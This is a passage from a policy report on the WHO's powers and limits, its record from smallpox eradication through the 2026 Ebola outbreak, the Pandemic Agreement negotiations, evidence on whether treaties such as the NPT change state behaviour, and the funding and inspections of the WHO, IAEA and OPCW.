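The WHO must then ask the government to verify the report, and the government has 24 hours to reply and share the information it has. In the IHR, "verification" means that the state itself confirms what is happening, whereas an IAEA inspector verifies a state's declaration by measuring the nuclear material.

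The WHO also offers to help assess the outbreak, if necessary by sending experts. If the government refuses and the danger is great enough, the WHO should share what it knows with other states, which is its main form of pressure. A government that reports promptly gets some protection in return, because the WHO generally keeps its information from other states until the disease has spread abroad, control measures look likely to fail or a similar condition applies.

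The next step is to decide whether the outbreak is a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). The Regulations define this as an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated response. The Director-General consults the affected government and calls an Emergency Committee of outside experts, which should include at least one whom the affected state has nominated. The state may present its case but cannot postpone the meeting. If the state disagrees that there is an emergency, the procedure goes ahead after 48 hours.

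The Director-General decides whether to declare a PHEIC after hearing the committee's advice, which is an unusual power for an international official. Governments have no vote, though the affected ones can still lobby. At the IAEA, a board of governments makes the comparable decision.

With the declaration, the Director-General issues temporary recommendations to the affected state and other states. For the port city, these might include isolating patients, tracing their contacts and screening passengers before they leave. The Director-General can also advise other countries not to close their borders. The recommendations expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them.

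### What the WHO cannot do

The WHO has no general right to enter a country. Its experts can visit only if the government lets them in, and they have no right to go through hospital records or take samples from a laboratory. Its inspections of the two laboratories that hold the last known stocks of smallpox virus are a special case.

The WHO also has no penalties for a state that hides an outbreak. Its Constitution lets the Assembly suspend a member's vote and services for unpaid dues or in "other exceptional circumstances", but the IHR do not define concealment as one of those circumstances. The IHR also have no equivalent of the IAEA's procedure for reporting a state to the Security Council. Disputes between states can go to arbitration only if the states involved agree.

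The WHO also cannot make states follow its advice on travel. A government may adopt stricter measures than the WHO recommends if it has scientific grounds and no less restrictive option would protect its people as well. If it turns travellers or goods away, or delays them for more than 24 hours, it must inform the WHO within 48 hours, give its reasons, and review the measure within three months. The WHO can ask it to reconsider, and a country affected by the measure can ask for talks. If forty countries banned flights from the port city against the WHO's advice, the city's national government could do little under the IHR beyond asking each of them for talks.

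### Why governments accepted these limits

Any country may be the source of one outbreak and try to keep out the next. So a government that gave the WHO power to enter hospitals or overrule travel bans would have to expect the WHO to use that power against it. The NPT's strongest supporters avoided this problem because the treaty exempted them from compulsory inspection, but the IHR impose the same duties on every party that accepts them.

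Penalties could also make outbreaks harder to detect, because the WHO learns of most outbreaks through a country's own doctors and laboratories. A government that expected punishment might discourage them from testing, and an undiagnosed outbreak is very hard to prove from outside. Poor countries have a further concern, because they could be punished for lacking laboratories they cannot afford. This probably helps explain the design of the new committee. The United States and the European Union wanted a body more focused on compliance, but governments largely followed a more political model from the WHO's African members.

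The weakness of this argument is that other countries punish honest reporting anyway. A government that announces an outbreak may lose tourists and exports within days, while one that hides it faces no legal penalty. Governments have more reason to report an outbreak if the news may come out regardless, so the WHO's authority to use unofficial reports is perhaps the most valuable part of the 2005 reform. Governments could accept it fairly easily because mobile phones and the internet had by then made outbreaks much harder to hide.

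## What has the WHO achieved, and where has it failed?

The WHO led the campaign that eradicated smallpox, the only human disease ever wiped out. Its record with new diseases is more mixed. It has raised the alarm within two weeks in some outbreaks and only after months in others, and the response has sometimes been slow even when the alarm came early.

### How the world got rid of smallpox

Smallpox killed about three in ten people who caught its severe form, and perhaps 300 million people in the twentieth century. In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, asked the Health Assembly to eradicate it, and the Assembly resolved to do so in 1959. Little happened for the next seven years. The WHO was already spending heavily on a campaign against malaria, so smallpox got only a handful of staff, and much of the vaccine in use was too weak to work.

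In 1966 the World Health Assembly approved, by two votes, an intensified smallpox eradication programme with a budget of $2.4 million a year. The Director-General, Marcelino Candau, expected it to fail. According to Donald Henderson, the American doctor who ran it, Candau wanted an American in charge so that the United States would take the blame. When the programme began in January 1967, smallpox was still endemic in 31 countries and infected 10 to 15 million people a year. Health services reported only about one case in a hundred.

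The original plan was to vaccinate at least 80 per cent of each population. If one patient would infect five others in a population without immunity, vaccinating 80 per cent cuts that number to one:

5 × (1 − 0.80) = 1

Any further vaccination should then make the outbreak shrink. But the formula assumes that vaccinated and unvaccinated people mix evenly. In practice, the people vaccinators missed often lived close together, and smallpox kept circulating among them.

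The American doctor William Foege found a better method in eastern Nigeria in December 1966, when he had too little vaccine for everyone. He asked missionaries with two-way radios to report cases, and his team vaccinated people in and around the affected villages. Transmission stopped within months, although the team had vaccinated fewer than half of the region's people.

This method, called surveillance and containment, became the core of the campaign. Health workers searched for cases, isolated each patient, vaccinated everyone who had been nearby and traced the source of the infection. They had time because symptoms took about twelve days to appear, and vaccination within roughly four days of exposure could still protect a person.

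Better tools also helped. Freeze-dried vaccine survived for weeks in tropical heat. The bifurcated needle, a short steel rod, held a drop of vaccine between its two prongs while a health worker pricked the skin 15 times. It needed about a quarter as much vaccine as older methods, and a villager could learn to use it in minutes.

The Soviet Union donated more than 1.4 billion doses of smallpox vaccine, and the United States financed and helped staff the campaign in 20 countries of West and Central Africa. The superpowers found it easier to cooperate on smallpox than on nuclear weapons because both wanted the same result and neither had to let the other inspect anything secret.

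India was among the hardest places to eliminate smallpox. It reported more than 180,000 cases in 1974, and over 100,000 workers then searched about 100 million households for more. India recorded its last case in May 1975. The historian Paul Greenough has documented that some teams in South Asia vaccinated people by force in the last stages of the campaign, which many accounts leave out.

Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, caught the last natural case of smallpox in October 1977 and survived. The World Health Assembly declared the disease eradicated on 8 May 1980. The intensified programme had cost about $300 million, of which the affected countries paid two-thirds. The WHO estimates that eradication has since saved more than $1 billion a year.

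Smallpox was unusually well suited to eradication. The virus infected only humans, so it could not return from an animal population. Almost every patient developed a distinctive rash, which villagers could recognise from a picture, and patients rarely infected anyone before falling ill. Survivors were immune for life, and one dose of vaccine protected people for years. Malaria and polio lack some of these features. The WHO gave up its global malaria eradication campaign in 1969, partly because mosquitoes had become resistant to insecticides. It set out in 1988 to eradicate polio by 2000 and has still not finished, partly because most infected people have no symptoms.

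### From first signal to alarm

When a new disease appears, the WHO's main task is to warn other countries early. The table shows how many days passed between the first report to the WHO and its formal alarm. It leaves out the time a disease spread before anyone told the WHO, which was sometimes much longer.

| Outbreak | First report to the WHO | Alarm | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 10 February 2003 | Global alert, 12 March 2003 | 30 |
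| H1N1 influenza | 12 April 2009 | PHEIC, 25 April 2009 | 13 |
| Ebola in West Africa | 23 March 2014 | PHEIC, 8 August 2014 | 138 |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | PHEIC, 30 January 2020 | 30 |
| Hantavirus on a cruise ship | 2 May 2026 | None | – |
| Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda | 5 May 2026 | PHEIC, 17 May 2026 | 12 |

### SARS and the WHO's unwritten powers

SARS appeared in the southern Chinese province of Guangdong in November 2002. On 10 February 2003 the WHO's Beijing office received an email about a contagious disease that had reportedly killed more than 100 people in Guangdong. The next day China reported 305 cases and five deaths. After hospital staff fell ill in Hanoi and Hong Kong, the WHO issued a global alert on 12 March. In April it advised travellers to avoid Hong Kong, Guangdong, Beijing and Toronto, among other places.

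The old Regulations covered a short list of diseases that did not include SARS, and they did not authorise the WHO to warn travellers away from a country. The WHO issued such warnings anyway, and its Director-General, Gro Harlem Brundtland, publicly criticised China for its delay in reporting the outbreak. Canada protested against the advice on Toronto, and the WHO withdrew it within a week. But no large group of governments tried to stop Brundtland, and in May the Assembly endorsed the use of unofficial reports.

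By July 2003 health services had contained SARS, after about 8,100 cases and 774 deaths. Brundtland's boldness probably helped, but so did the biology of the disease. Like smallpox patients, people with SARS were most infectious when visibly ill, so hospitals could stop the spread by isolating them.

### Influenza in 2009 and the charge of over-reaction

The WHO declared its first public health emergency of international concern over H1N1 influenza, 13 days after Mexico reported an unusual outbreak. In June 2009 it declared a pandemic, which triggered contracts that required several governments to buy vaccine. The disease turned out to be mild for most people, and European governments were left with millions of unused doses.

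Critics accused the WHO of exaggerating the danger of the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic. In 2010 the medical journal BMJ reported that experts who had helped write WHO guidance on influenza drugs had also taken money from the drugs' makers. The WHO kept the names of its Emergency Committee members secret while the committee was working. Shortly before declaring the pandemic, it had also removed the phrase "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" from a description of pandemics on its website.

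A review committee under the American doctor Harvey Fineberg replied in 2011 that it had found no evidence of misconduct or commercial influence on the decisions. It said the WHO had published the reference to mass deaths by mistake and had never made severity part of its formal definition. But it criticised the secrecy and the lack of a measure of severity. Researchers estimated in 2012 that the virus had killed between 151,700 and 575,400 people in its first year, far more than the roughly 18,500 laboratory-confirmed deaths. That toll is similar to that of an ordinary influenza season, though most of the dead were under 65. The early alarm was reasonable, since nobody could know in April how severe the disease would be, but the WHO should have said more clearly in June that most cases were mild.

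### Ebola in 2014 and the cost of waiting

The Ebola epidemic in West Africa probably began in Guinea in December 2013. The WHO announced it in March 2014 but did not declare a PHEIC until August. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières had called the epidemic "out of control" in June. Internal emails that the Associated Press later obtained show that WHO officials discussed a declaration that month but feared it would anger the affected countries and harm their economies.

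An independent panel led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam, concluded in 2015 that the delay was unjustifiable. Its report also blamed governments, many of which had neglected the laboratories and staff that the Regulations required or had imposed travel bans against the WHO's advice. In the WHO's defence, every earlier Ebola outbreak had ended after fewer than 500 cases, and governments had let the budget for outbreak response shrink. These points explain why officials were slow in March, but not why they were still waiting in July.

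After the epidemic, the WHO set up an emergency programme and a contingency fund that it could spend at once. But it was slow again when Ebola broke out in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) in August 2018. Think Global Health's *Charting Ebola Responses* (2026) finds that, of the Ebola outbreaks it compares, this one had the longest delay before a PHEIC was declared. The declaration took almost a year because the Emergency Committee advised against it three times. Some members feared that other countries would respond by closing their borders.

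### COVID-19

On 31 December 2019 the WHO picked up a notice from health officials in Wuhan about pneumonia cases of unknown cause. It asked China for details the next day and received them on 3 January, after the 24-hour limit in the Regulations. A Chinese scientist published the virus's genome on 11 January. Thailand confirmed the first case outside China on 13 January, and China acknowledged on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. The Emergency Committee met on 22 and 23 January but was divided. Tedros, the Director-General, flew to Beijing and then declared a PHEIC on 30 January, when laboratories had confirmed fewer than 100 cases outside China.

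Critics accused the WHO of trusting China too much. On 14 January it repeated the Chinese authorities' finding that there was no clear evidence of spread between people, and Tedros praised China's openness. In recordings obtained by the Associated Press, WHO officials complained privately that China was giving them too little data. The officials defend themselves by saying that the WHO had no right to enter China and could have lost what access it had by criticising the government publicly. Brundtland had taken that risk in 2003, but it is uncertain whether this would have worked with a more powerful China.

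The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by the former heads of government Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, concluded in May 2021 that the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, could have declared a public health emergency of international concern by 22 January 2020, eight days before he did. It criticized governments more strongly, because most of them waited to see what would happen and so made February 2020 a "lost month". The eight-day delay therefore mattered less than the five or six weeks that followed. The panel recommended that the WHO be able to publish reports and send investigators without a government's permission. The 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations did not give the WHO the right to send investigators without that permission.

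The WHO has also been criticized for advising against travel bans. Australia and New Zealand closed their borders in March 2020 and had very few COVID-19 deaths that year, which suggests that the advice was wrong for some countries. The WHO usually replies that bans discourage honest reporting, and South Africa's experience supports this argument. After scientists there reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, dozens of countries banned flights from southern Africa within days.

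### The search for the origin

The WHO has been unable to establish where COVID-19 came from. A joint team of international and Chinese experts visited Wuhan in early 2021. In its report, the team called spread through an intermediate animal "likely to very likely" and a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". Tedros, the WHO's director-general, said the day it was published that the team had struggled to get raw data and that no hypothesis had been ruled out. In July he proposed a second phase that would include audits of laboratories in Wuhan, but China refused.

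A new WHO advisory group reported in June 2025 that most of the available evidence pointed to Covid-19 spreading to humans from animals, directly or through another host, but that it could not rule out a laboratory accident. China had not provided hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, detailed information on animals in Wuhan's markets, or records of work and safety at the city's laboratories. China says it has shared what it has and that other governments are using the question for political ends. They may well be, but that does not explain why China cannot release the records. Without a right of inspection, the WHO cannot settle the question, and the evidence becomes harder to recover each year.

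### Two outbreaks in 2026

On 2 May 2026 Britain told the WHO about severe respiratory illness on the cruise ship MV Hondius, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Hantavirus at Sea* (2026). The first passenger had died three weeks earlier. Other passengers had since left the ship at Saint Helena and travelled on to several countries. The cause was the Andes virus, the only hantavirus known to spread between people. The WHO informed 12 countries whose citizens had gone ashore, and predicted at a briefing on 7 May that there would be no large epidemic, because the virus spread only through prolonged close contact (Donmez, *WHO says hantavirus outbreak on cruise ship not expected to trigger large*, 2026).

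The prediction was right. AFP's *WHO declares cruise ship hantavirus outbreak over* (2026) gives a final count of 13 confirmed or probable cases, including three deaths. Health authorities in 33 countries and territories followed more than 650 contacts. The WHO rated the global risk as low and did not declare a PHEIC.

The Ebola outbreak in the DRC was far worse, and the WHO did declare a PHEIC. On 5 May it learned that an unknown illness had killed four health workers within four days in Ituri, a north-eastern province. A laboratory there tested 20 samples with a standard Ebola test, and all were negative (WHO, 2026). The cause was the Bundibugyo virus, a rarer species that the common tests often miss, and only a laboratory in the capital, Kinshasa, could identify it. The result came on 15 May, and Tedros declared a PHEIC two days later. He told reporters that no Director-General had done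 so without first convening an Emergency Committee (WHO, 2026). The committee agreed with him on 19 May. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) explains that the event did not meet the criteria for a pandemic emergency, the higher level of alarm.

By the time of the declaration, there were 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. The WHO first estimated that the virus had spread undetected for four weeks, but soon said the outbreak had probably begun two months earlier (Reuters, *Ebola likely circulating in Congo for 2 months*, 2026).

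Some critics blamed the WHO for waiting ten days to announce the outbreak, while others blamed American cuts to foreign aid for weakening disease surveillance. Think Global Health notes that the WHO was waiting for confirmatory tests, and that gaps in local testing and transport may explain much of the delay. An earlier warning about an unidentified fatal illness might have saved some time, but far more was lost before 5 May, while the WHO had still heard nothing. The effect of the aid cuts is hard to judge because fighting and displacement in Ituri would have made detection difficult anyway.

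By August the epidemic was the second-largest Ebola outbreak on record, and Tedros said the virus "had a big head start", according to Xinhua's *DR Congo Ebola outbreak remains global health emergency as cases surge* (2026). WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports that the DRC had confirmed 12,550 cases and 6,209 deaths by 2 December. By comparison, the West African epidemic killed 11,325 people. No approved vaccine exists for the Bundibugyo virus, and health workers have been following only about 80 per cent of contacts each week, below their target of 95 per cent.

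Some governments also imposed blanket travel restrictions against the WHO's advice, and Tedros complained in November that these were hindering the response (RTTNews, *Ebola Cases More Than Double In 3 Months In DR Congo*, 2026). The WHO had declared this PHEIC faster than any other in the table. A declaration can attract money and attention, but it does not remove the obstacles to tracing contacts in a war zone or provide a vaccine where none exists.

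### The Pandemic Agreement

On 20 May 2025 the World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty meant to correct failures in the response to COVID-19. Rich countries had bought most of the early vaccine supply, and poorer ones could not at first protect even their health workers. Health Policy Watch's *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New ‘Method’* reports Namibia's recollection that people in developing countries died while vaccines sat unused in warehouses elsewhere.

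The central bargain is in an unfinished annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would give the WHO access to 20 per cent of the vaccines, medicines and tests they produce during a pandemic emergency, donating at least half of that share and selling the rest to the WHO at an affordable price.

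Governments have made a similar bargain before. Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1 bird flu around the start of 2007 because companies were using them to develop vaccines that it could not afford. The dispute led to a 2011 WHO framework under which countries share influenza samples in return for vaccines and other benefits. The new annex would extend this arrangement to other pathogens, but negotiators disagree about most of the details.

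| Issue | Africa Group and many other developing countries | European Union and other richer countries |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Standard binding contracts, agreed in advance | Flexible terms, with lighter duties for early research |
| Control of samples and data | Countries or regions keep them and control access | Existing laboratories and databases share them under common rules |
| Access to sequences | Only for users who accept binding terms | An open route as well as a conditional one |

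*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) sets out the European argument that rigid contracts could slow research, burden small companies and push users to get pathogens elsewhere. COVID-19 shows the value of open access. The American company Moderna settled its vaccine design two days after the virus's genome, sequenced in China, appeared online.

Developing countries answer that an open route would let companies opt out of sharing benefits (Medicines Law & Policy (2026), in *World Health Organization Members ask for more time to solve difficult negotiations*). This seems right, because a company that can download a sequence freely has little reason to sign a contract for it. Pakistan, speaking for the Eastern Mediterranean countries, also argued in November that countries will share more quickly "when they can see what comes back" (Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat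 Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). Neither side has shown how to keep sequences open to researchers while making companies pay to use them.

The sides also disagree about when benefits should begin. *Talks Deadlock* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that under the draft discussed in March 2026, companies would donate products only in a pandemic, not in an ordinary PHEIC. The 2026 Ebola outbreak would not have qualified, so the DRC could have shared the Bundibugyo virus at once and still not been entitled to any of these doses.

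The annex was due in May 2026, but at the end of April the 17-page draft still had 450 pairs of brackets around disputed text. On 22 May the Assembly extended the deadline to May 2027. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that in November negotiators announced "significant progress" and planned three more rounds of talks between January and March. The United States, which has left the WHO, is making separate deals with African governments that could let it obtain pathogen data outside the system.

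Some campaigners want to end the deadlock with a vote, since developing countries are a majority in the Assembly. Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement on Hold* (2026) counts about 100 low- and middle-income countries in favour of mandatory benefit-sharing. They might win a vote, but the treaty would bind only the countries that ratified it. If the countries where the main vaccine makers are based stayed out, the WHO could collect the 20 per cent from only a few companies.

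## Do such agencies change what states do?

Governments keep most of the treaties they sign, but this does not show that treaties change their behaviour, because governments often sign treaties that ask for what they already intend to do. To find out whether the IAEA or the WHO makes a difference, researchers have to estimate what member states would have done without it. They have tried this for the NPT, with encouraging but uncertain results. Making such an estimate is much harder for the International Health Regulations, because nearly every country is a party, which leaves almost none for comparison.

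### States that would have behaved well anyway

Comparing a treaty's members with non-members can make the treaty seem to have an enormous effect when it has none, if most of the countries that sign never wanted what it bans. Suppose 100 countries could sign a treaty against the bomb. All 80 that don't want a bomb sign, along with four of the 20 that do. If the treaty has no effect, all 20 still try to build one. They include only four of the 84 members, or about 5 per cent, but all 16 of the non-members.

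Downs, Rocke and Barsoom raised this selection problem in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996). They were responding to scholars who had found that states usually comply with treaties even when there is little enforcement, and who concluded that most breaches come from unclear rules or weak administration and that help works better than punishment. Downs and his co-authors compared judging cooperation by compliance to judging school orchestras by counting their mistakes. An orchestra that rehearses less may still make few mistakes because it has switched to easier music, and governments can likewise choose treaties that require little of them.

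They also used a model of tariffs to show why harder treaties need more enforcement. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them. Each would gain by cheating while the other kept its word, so each threatens to answer cheating with a period of high tariffs. A threat lasting two periods is enough to protect a 5 per cent cut. Even a threat to end cooperation for ever cannot protect a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the pattern has a general cause, which is that the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating as a treaty requires more.

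von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, looked for selection in a real agreement, Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty. Countries that accept it promise not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. In data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, countries that had signed restricted payments in 26 per cent of the yearly observations, and the others in 76 per cent. But much of the change came before signing. The share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent, starting about four years before they signed. The Fund itself encouraged countries to sign once they had removed their restrictions. After von Stein adjusted for motives that nobody can observe directly, the legal promise seemed to have little effect of its own.

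Beth Simmons, whose data von Stein had used, and Daniel Hopkins disputed this in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005). They questioned the statistical method and argued that a treaty can attract well-behaved states and also hold them to their promise later. The second point is surely right, because evidence of selection weakens the case that a treaty changes behavior but doesn't prove that it has no effect.

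### The evidence on the NPT

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to reduce the selection problem in a 2016 article, *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* They used observable characteristics to estimate how likely each country was to ratify the NPT in each year, then matched members with non-members that otherwise looked alike. The estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 1.14 per cent for members and 6.65 per cent for non-members.

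*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, a commentary from the American think tank CSIS, calls this the most credible statistical answer so far. Of 13 earlier studies, six found less proliferation among NPT members, and seven found mixed results or no clear link.

Matching can account only for differences that researchers can see. A government that wants a bomb has good reason to hide it, so two countries that look alike in the data may have had different intentions. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their result. But there is direct evidence that governments select themselves into such treaties. Fuhrmann and Li, in *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, studied the 109 states eligible to join regional nuclear-weapon-free zones. States with military conflicts or nuclear resources, which have more reason or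 more ability to build a bomb, were less likely to ratify. Researchers also have few nuclear programmes to study and often disagree about when a programme began, so reclassifying one or two can change the result.

Selection cannot explain everything, because governments change. One government may join the NPT in good faith and a later one may want the bomb. The later government then has to deceive the inspectors or expel them, and expelling them would alert its enemies. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* points out that no country has produced nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its safeguards. North Korea left the treaty before its first test. The treaty has probably reduced proliferation, though perhaps by less than the sixfold difference suggests.

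### What 224 studies found

A broader and less encouraging review, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022), gathered 224 statistical studies of treaties and combined the results of the 82 better ones. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects governments intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable benefit on average.

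The team also compared four features of treaty design outside trade and finance: enforcement mechanisms, complaint procedures, oversight and transparency. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were associated with better results. Treaties negotiated in smaller groups also tended to do better, possibly because large groups weaken the text to reach consensus. Effects were larger at signing than after ratification or entry into force, which suggests that the negotiations themselves may influence governments.

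IAEA inspectors cannot punish anyone, but other governments can act on what they find. A review that sorts treaties by their own clauses may miss this kind of enforcement, so its finding on oversight may count less against the IAEA than it seems to. The NPT may also have succeeded even if security treaties on average have not.

The result on enforcement is suggestive rather than conclusive, because governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they expect to keep. Such selection may also explain the success of trade and finance treaties, since von Stein found that Article VIII, a finance agreement, had little independent effect. Hoffman and colleagues have better evidence that weak treaties often achieve less than intended than that adding a penalty clause would fix them.

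### Other reasons why only nine states have the bomb

Ten countries have built nuclear weapons, and one of them, South Africa, later gave them up. Six of the ten built them in the 25 years before the NPT took effect in 1970, and only four in the 56 years since. The treaty could explain this slowdown, but so could alliances, American pressure and the cost of a bomb.

Alliances reduce a state's need for nuclear weapons. Robichaud writes in Asterisk that after India's 1974 nuclear test, the United States renewed its promises to protect allies that went without such weapons, while the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions in Eastern Europe. This helps explain why West Germany and Japan didn't build a bomb, but not why Sweden, which was neutral, considered building one and decided against it. Protection was also not always enough, since Britain and France built their own weapons while belonging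 to NATO.

American pressure mattered most where an ally had begun to prepare for a bomb. The NPT alone failed to restrain the governments of South Korea and Taiwan. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 but kept secretly working towards a bomb until the United States threatened to reconsider its protection. Taiwan had also accepted the treaty, and the United States made it close a research reactor in 1988 after a Taiwanese scientist told the CIA about the government's weapons work.

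The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman model the early NPT as collusion between the superpowers, each of which kept its own allies in line. CSIS doubts that this is the whole explanation, because the treaty outlasted the Cold War and then gained China, France, Argentina and Brazil as members. However, *A subtle call to greatness* argues that American dominance in the 1990s strengthened non-proliferation and helped Washington make the treaty permanent in 1995. If so, the treaty's survival is weak evidence that it works without a powerful sponsor.

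The simplest explanation for why more states have not built nuclear weapons is that a bomb programme takes years and may provoke sanctions or an attack. But these obstacles partly depend on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Export controls and inspections make a secret programme slower and riskier, and pressure is easier to justify when a government has broken a promise. No one can say how much each factor contributed. The treaty seems to have worked best where a powerful state was prepared to act on a violation.

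### Who pays for the agencies

An agency also needs funding that its members cannot easily withdraw. The IAEA and the WHO differ almost as much in their finances as in their powers.

| | IAEA | WHO |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | More than €400 million a year (regular budget) | $4.2 billion for 2026–27, or about $2.1 billion a year |
| Share from assessed contributions | Nearly all of the regular budget; gifts pay for most technical help | About a third as planned; about a quarter without American dues |
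| Staff | About 2,500 | About 9,400 in January 2025; about 7,000 planned for mid-2026 |
| Largest payer of dues | United States, about 25 per cent | China, about 20 per cent, since the United States left |
| Access | Inspectors have legal rights of entry under safeguards agreements | Experts need the government's consent |

Assessed contributions give the IAEA's inspectors a fairly steady income. The WHO has a larger budget but depends on gifts, which donors often reserve for particular diseases or projects. It cannot freely move this money to a new outbreak, and a donor can stop giving without leaving the organisation.

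### The American withdrawal from the WHO

President Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. He had started to withdraw in 2020, but President Biden cancelled the process. The withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026, after the required year's notice. Trump blamed the WHO for its handling of COVID-19 and for failing to reform, and complained that the United States paid far more than China. This was true of voluntary contributions, which made up most of the American funding, but the two countries' mandatory dues had become nearly equal.

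The United States supplied roughly a sixth of the WHO's income in 2022–23. The WHO planned to spend $5.3 billion in 2026–27, but members approved only $4.2 billion, even after agreeing to raise their dues by a fifth. The WHO then planned to cut about 2,400 posts, a quarter of its staff, by mid-2026. The United States was not the only cause, since other rich countries were also reducing foreign aid. The United States also left about $260 million in dues unpaid, despite the condition Congress set in 1948, and the WHO has no practical way to collect the money.

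In 2022 the WHO's members agreed to raise their dues, called assessed contributions, gradually to half of its core budget. This would protect the WHO from donors who change their minds, but less from the departure of a large member, because a country's dues depend mainly on the size of its economy.

Other agencies also depend on money that a member can withhold. In 1982 the United States suspended its payments to the IAEA and stopped taking part in its work after the General Conference rejected Israel's credentials. It returned the next year, once it had assurances about Israel's rights. In 2002 it threatened to withhold its dues from the OPCW unless members removed the Director-General, José Bustani, whom it accused of bad management. They voted him out, but Bustani says the real reason was his attempt to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which would have complicated the American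 case for war.

### Chemical weapons

The OPCW verifies the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and now has 193 members. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that the OPCW was modeled on the IAEA. The OPCW is a useful test case for AI and biotechnology because it regularly inspects private companies, many of which make chemicals with both peaceful and military uses.

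Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. OPCW inspectors monitored the destruction, and the United States destroyed the last of its declared stockpile in July 2023. This is a remarkable result, but it is partly because some members had already decided to disarm. Congress had ordered the destruction of most American chemical weapons in 1985, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1990 to destroy most of theirs. The treaty extended this commitment to other countries and let members check that others were keeping it.

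The OPCW can inspect around 5,000 industrial plants. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, it inspected about 240 a year, or each plant about once every 20 years on average, although inspectors visit the riskiest ones more often. American chemical companies supported the treaty and helped shape the inspection rules, which protected their trade secrets. The treaty also restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that haven't joined, so companies in those countries risked losing customers.

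Members can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, public or private. The inspected state may get as little as 12 hours' notice and has no right to refuse. The 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority. This formal power is stronger than any the IAEA has, but no member has ever used it. As with the IAEA's special inspections, a request would amount to an accusation. The requesting government might also have to reveal secret intelligence, and would look foolish if inspectors found nothing. The United States weakened the rule further with a 1998 law that allows its president to refuse such an inspection on national security grounds. The threat of an inspection may still deter cheating, but there is no way to measure whether it does.

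Syria is a clearer test of whether outside pressure can change a state's behaviour, because its government plainly did not join the Chemical Weapons Convention out of commitment to its rules. In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and the United States threatened air strikes. Russia and the United States then negotiated a deal under which Syria joined the treaty and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Ships had carried them all away by June 2014.

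But Syria had not declared everything, and its forces used chemical weapons again. In 2017 Russia vetoed an extension for the joint UN and OPCW team that had blamed Syria for some of the attacks. OPCW members responded in 2018 by voting to let the organisation identify attackers itself, a decision the Security Council could not block. The organisation's findings led members to suspend Syria's rights in 2021 but did not force the government to disclose what it had not declared. Inspectors gained much better access only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024.

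The OPCW has been more cautious with Russia. In May 2024 the United States accused Russian forces of using chloropicrin, a choking agent, against Ukrainian troops, which Russia denies. At Ukraine's request, OPCW experts examined samples from the front line and found CS, a riot-control gas that the treaty bans in warfare. They did not say who had used it. Wasil notes that the OPCW had opened no official investigation into the American allegations by late 2024, and no member has requested a challenge inspection. Russia had already lost its seat on the Executive Council in a November 2023 vote, but remains a member.

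### When an agency is likely to make a difference

The evidence supports five conditions, some more firmly than others.

- Other governments are willing to penalise cheating. Enforcement was the only design feature that Hoffman and colleagues could link to better results, and Syria gave up its declared chemicals only under threat of attack.
- The penalty is large enough for what the rules demand. In the model by Downs and his co-authors, a small tariff cut needs only a brief punishment, while very deep cuts fail even under a permanent one.
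- The members include states that might otherwise break the rules. Fuhrmann and Li's findings suggest that these states are the least likely to join voluntarily, so they may need an incentive, such as the access to trade that helped to win over the chemical industry.
- Inspections are routine. The OPCW visits chemical plants every year without accusing anyone, while its members have never used the stronger challenge inspection.
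- The agency can survive the loss of its largest contributor. The WHO has had to cut a quarter of its posts, although it still operates. This condition conflicts with the need for enforcement, because a country powerful enough to punish others is usually also one of the largest contributors.

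## Could an agency inspect biotechnology?

Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, the older Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, although governments spent six years trying to add them. An international agency could inspect some laboratories and check that companies screen DNA orders. But it could not keep accounts of germs as the IAEA does of uranium, so it could give much less assurance than the IAEA that no state was making weapons.

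### A ban without inspectors

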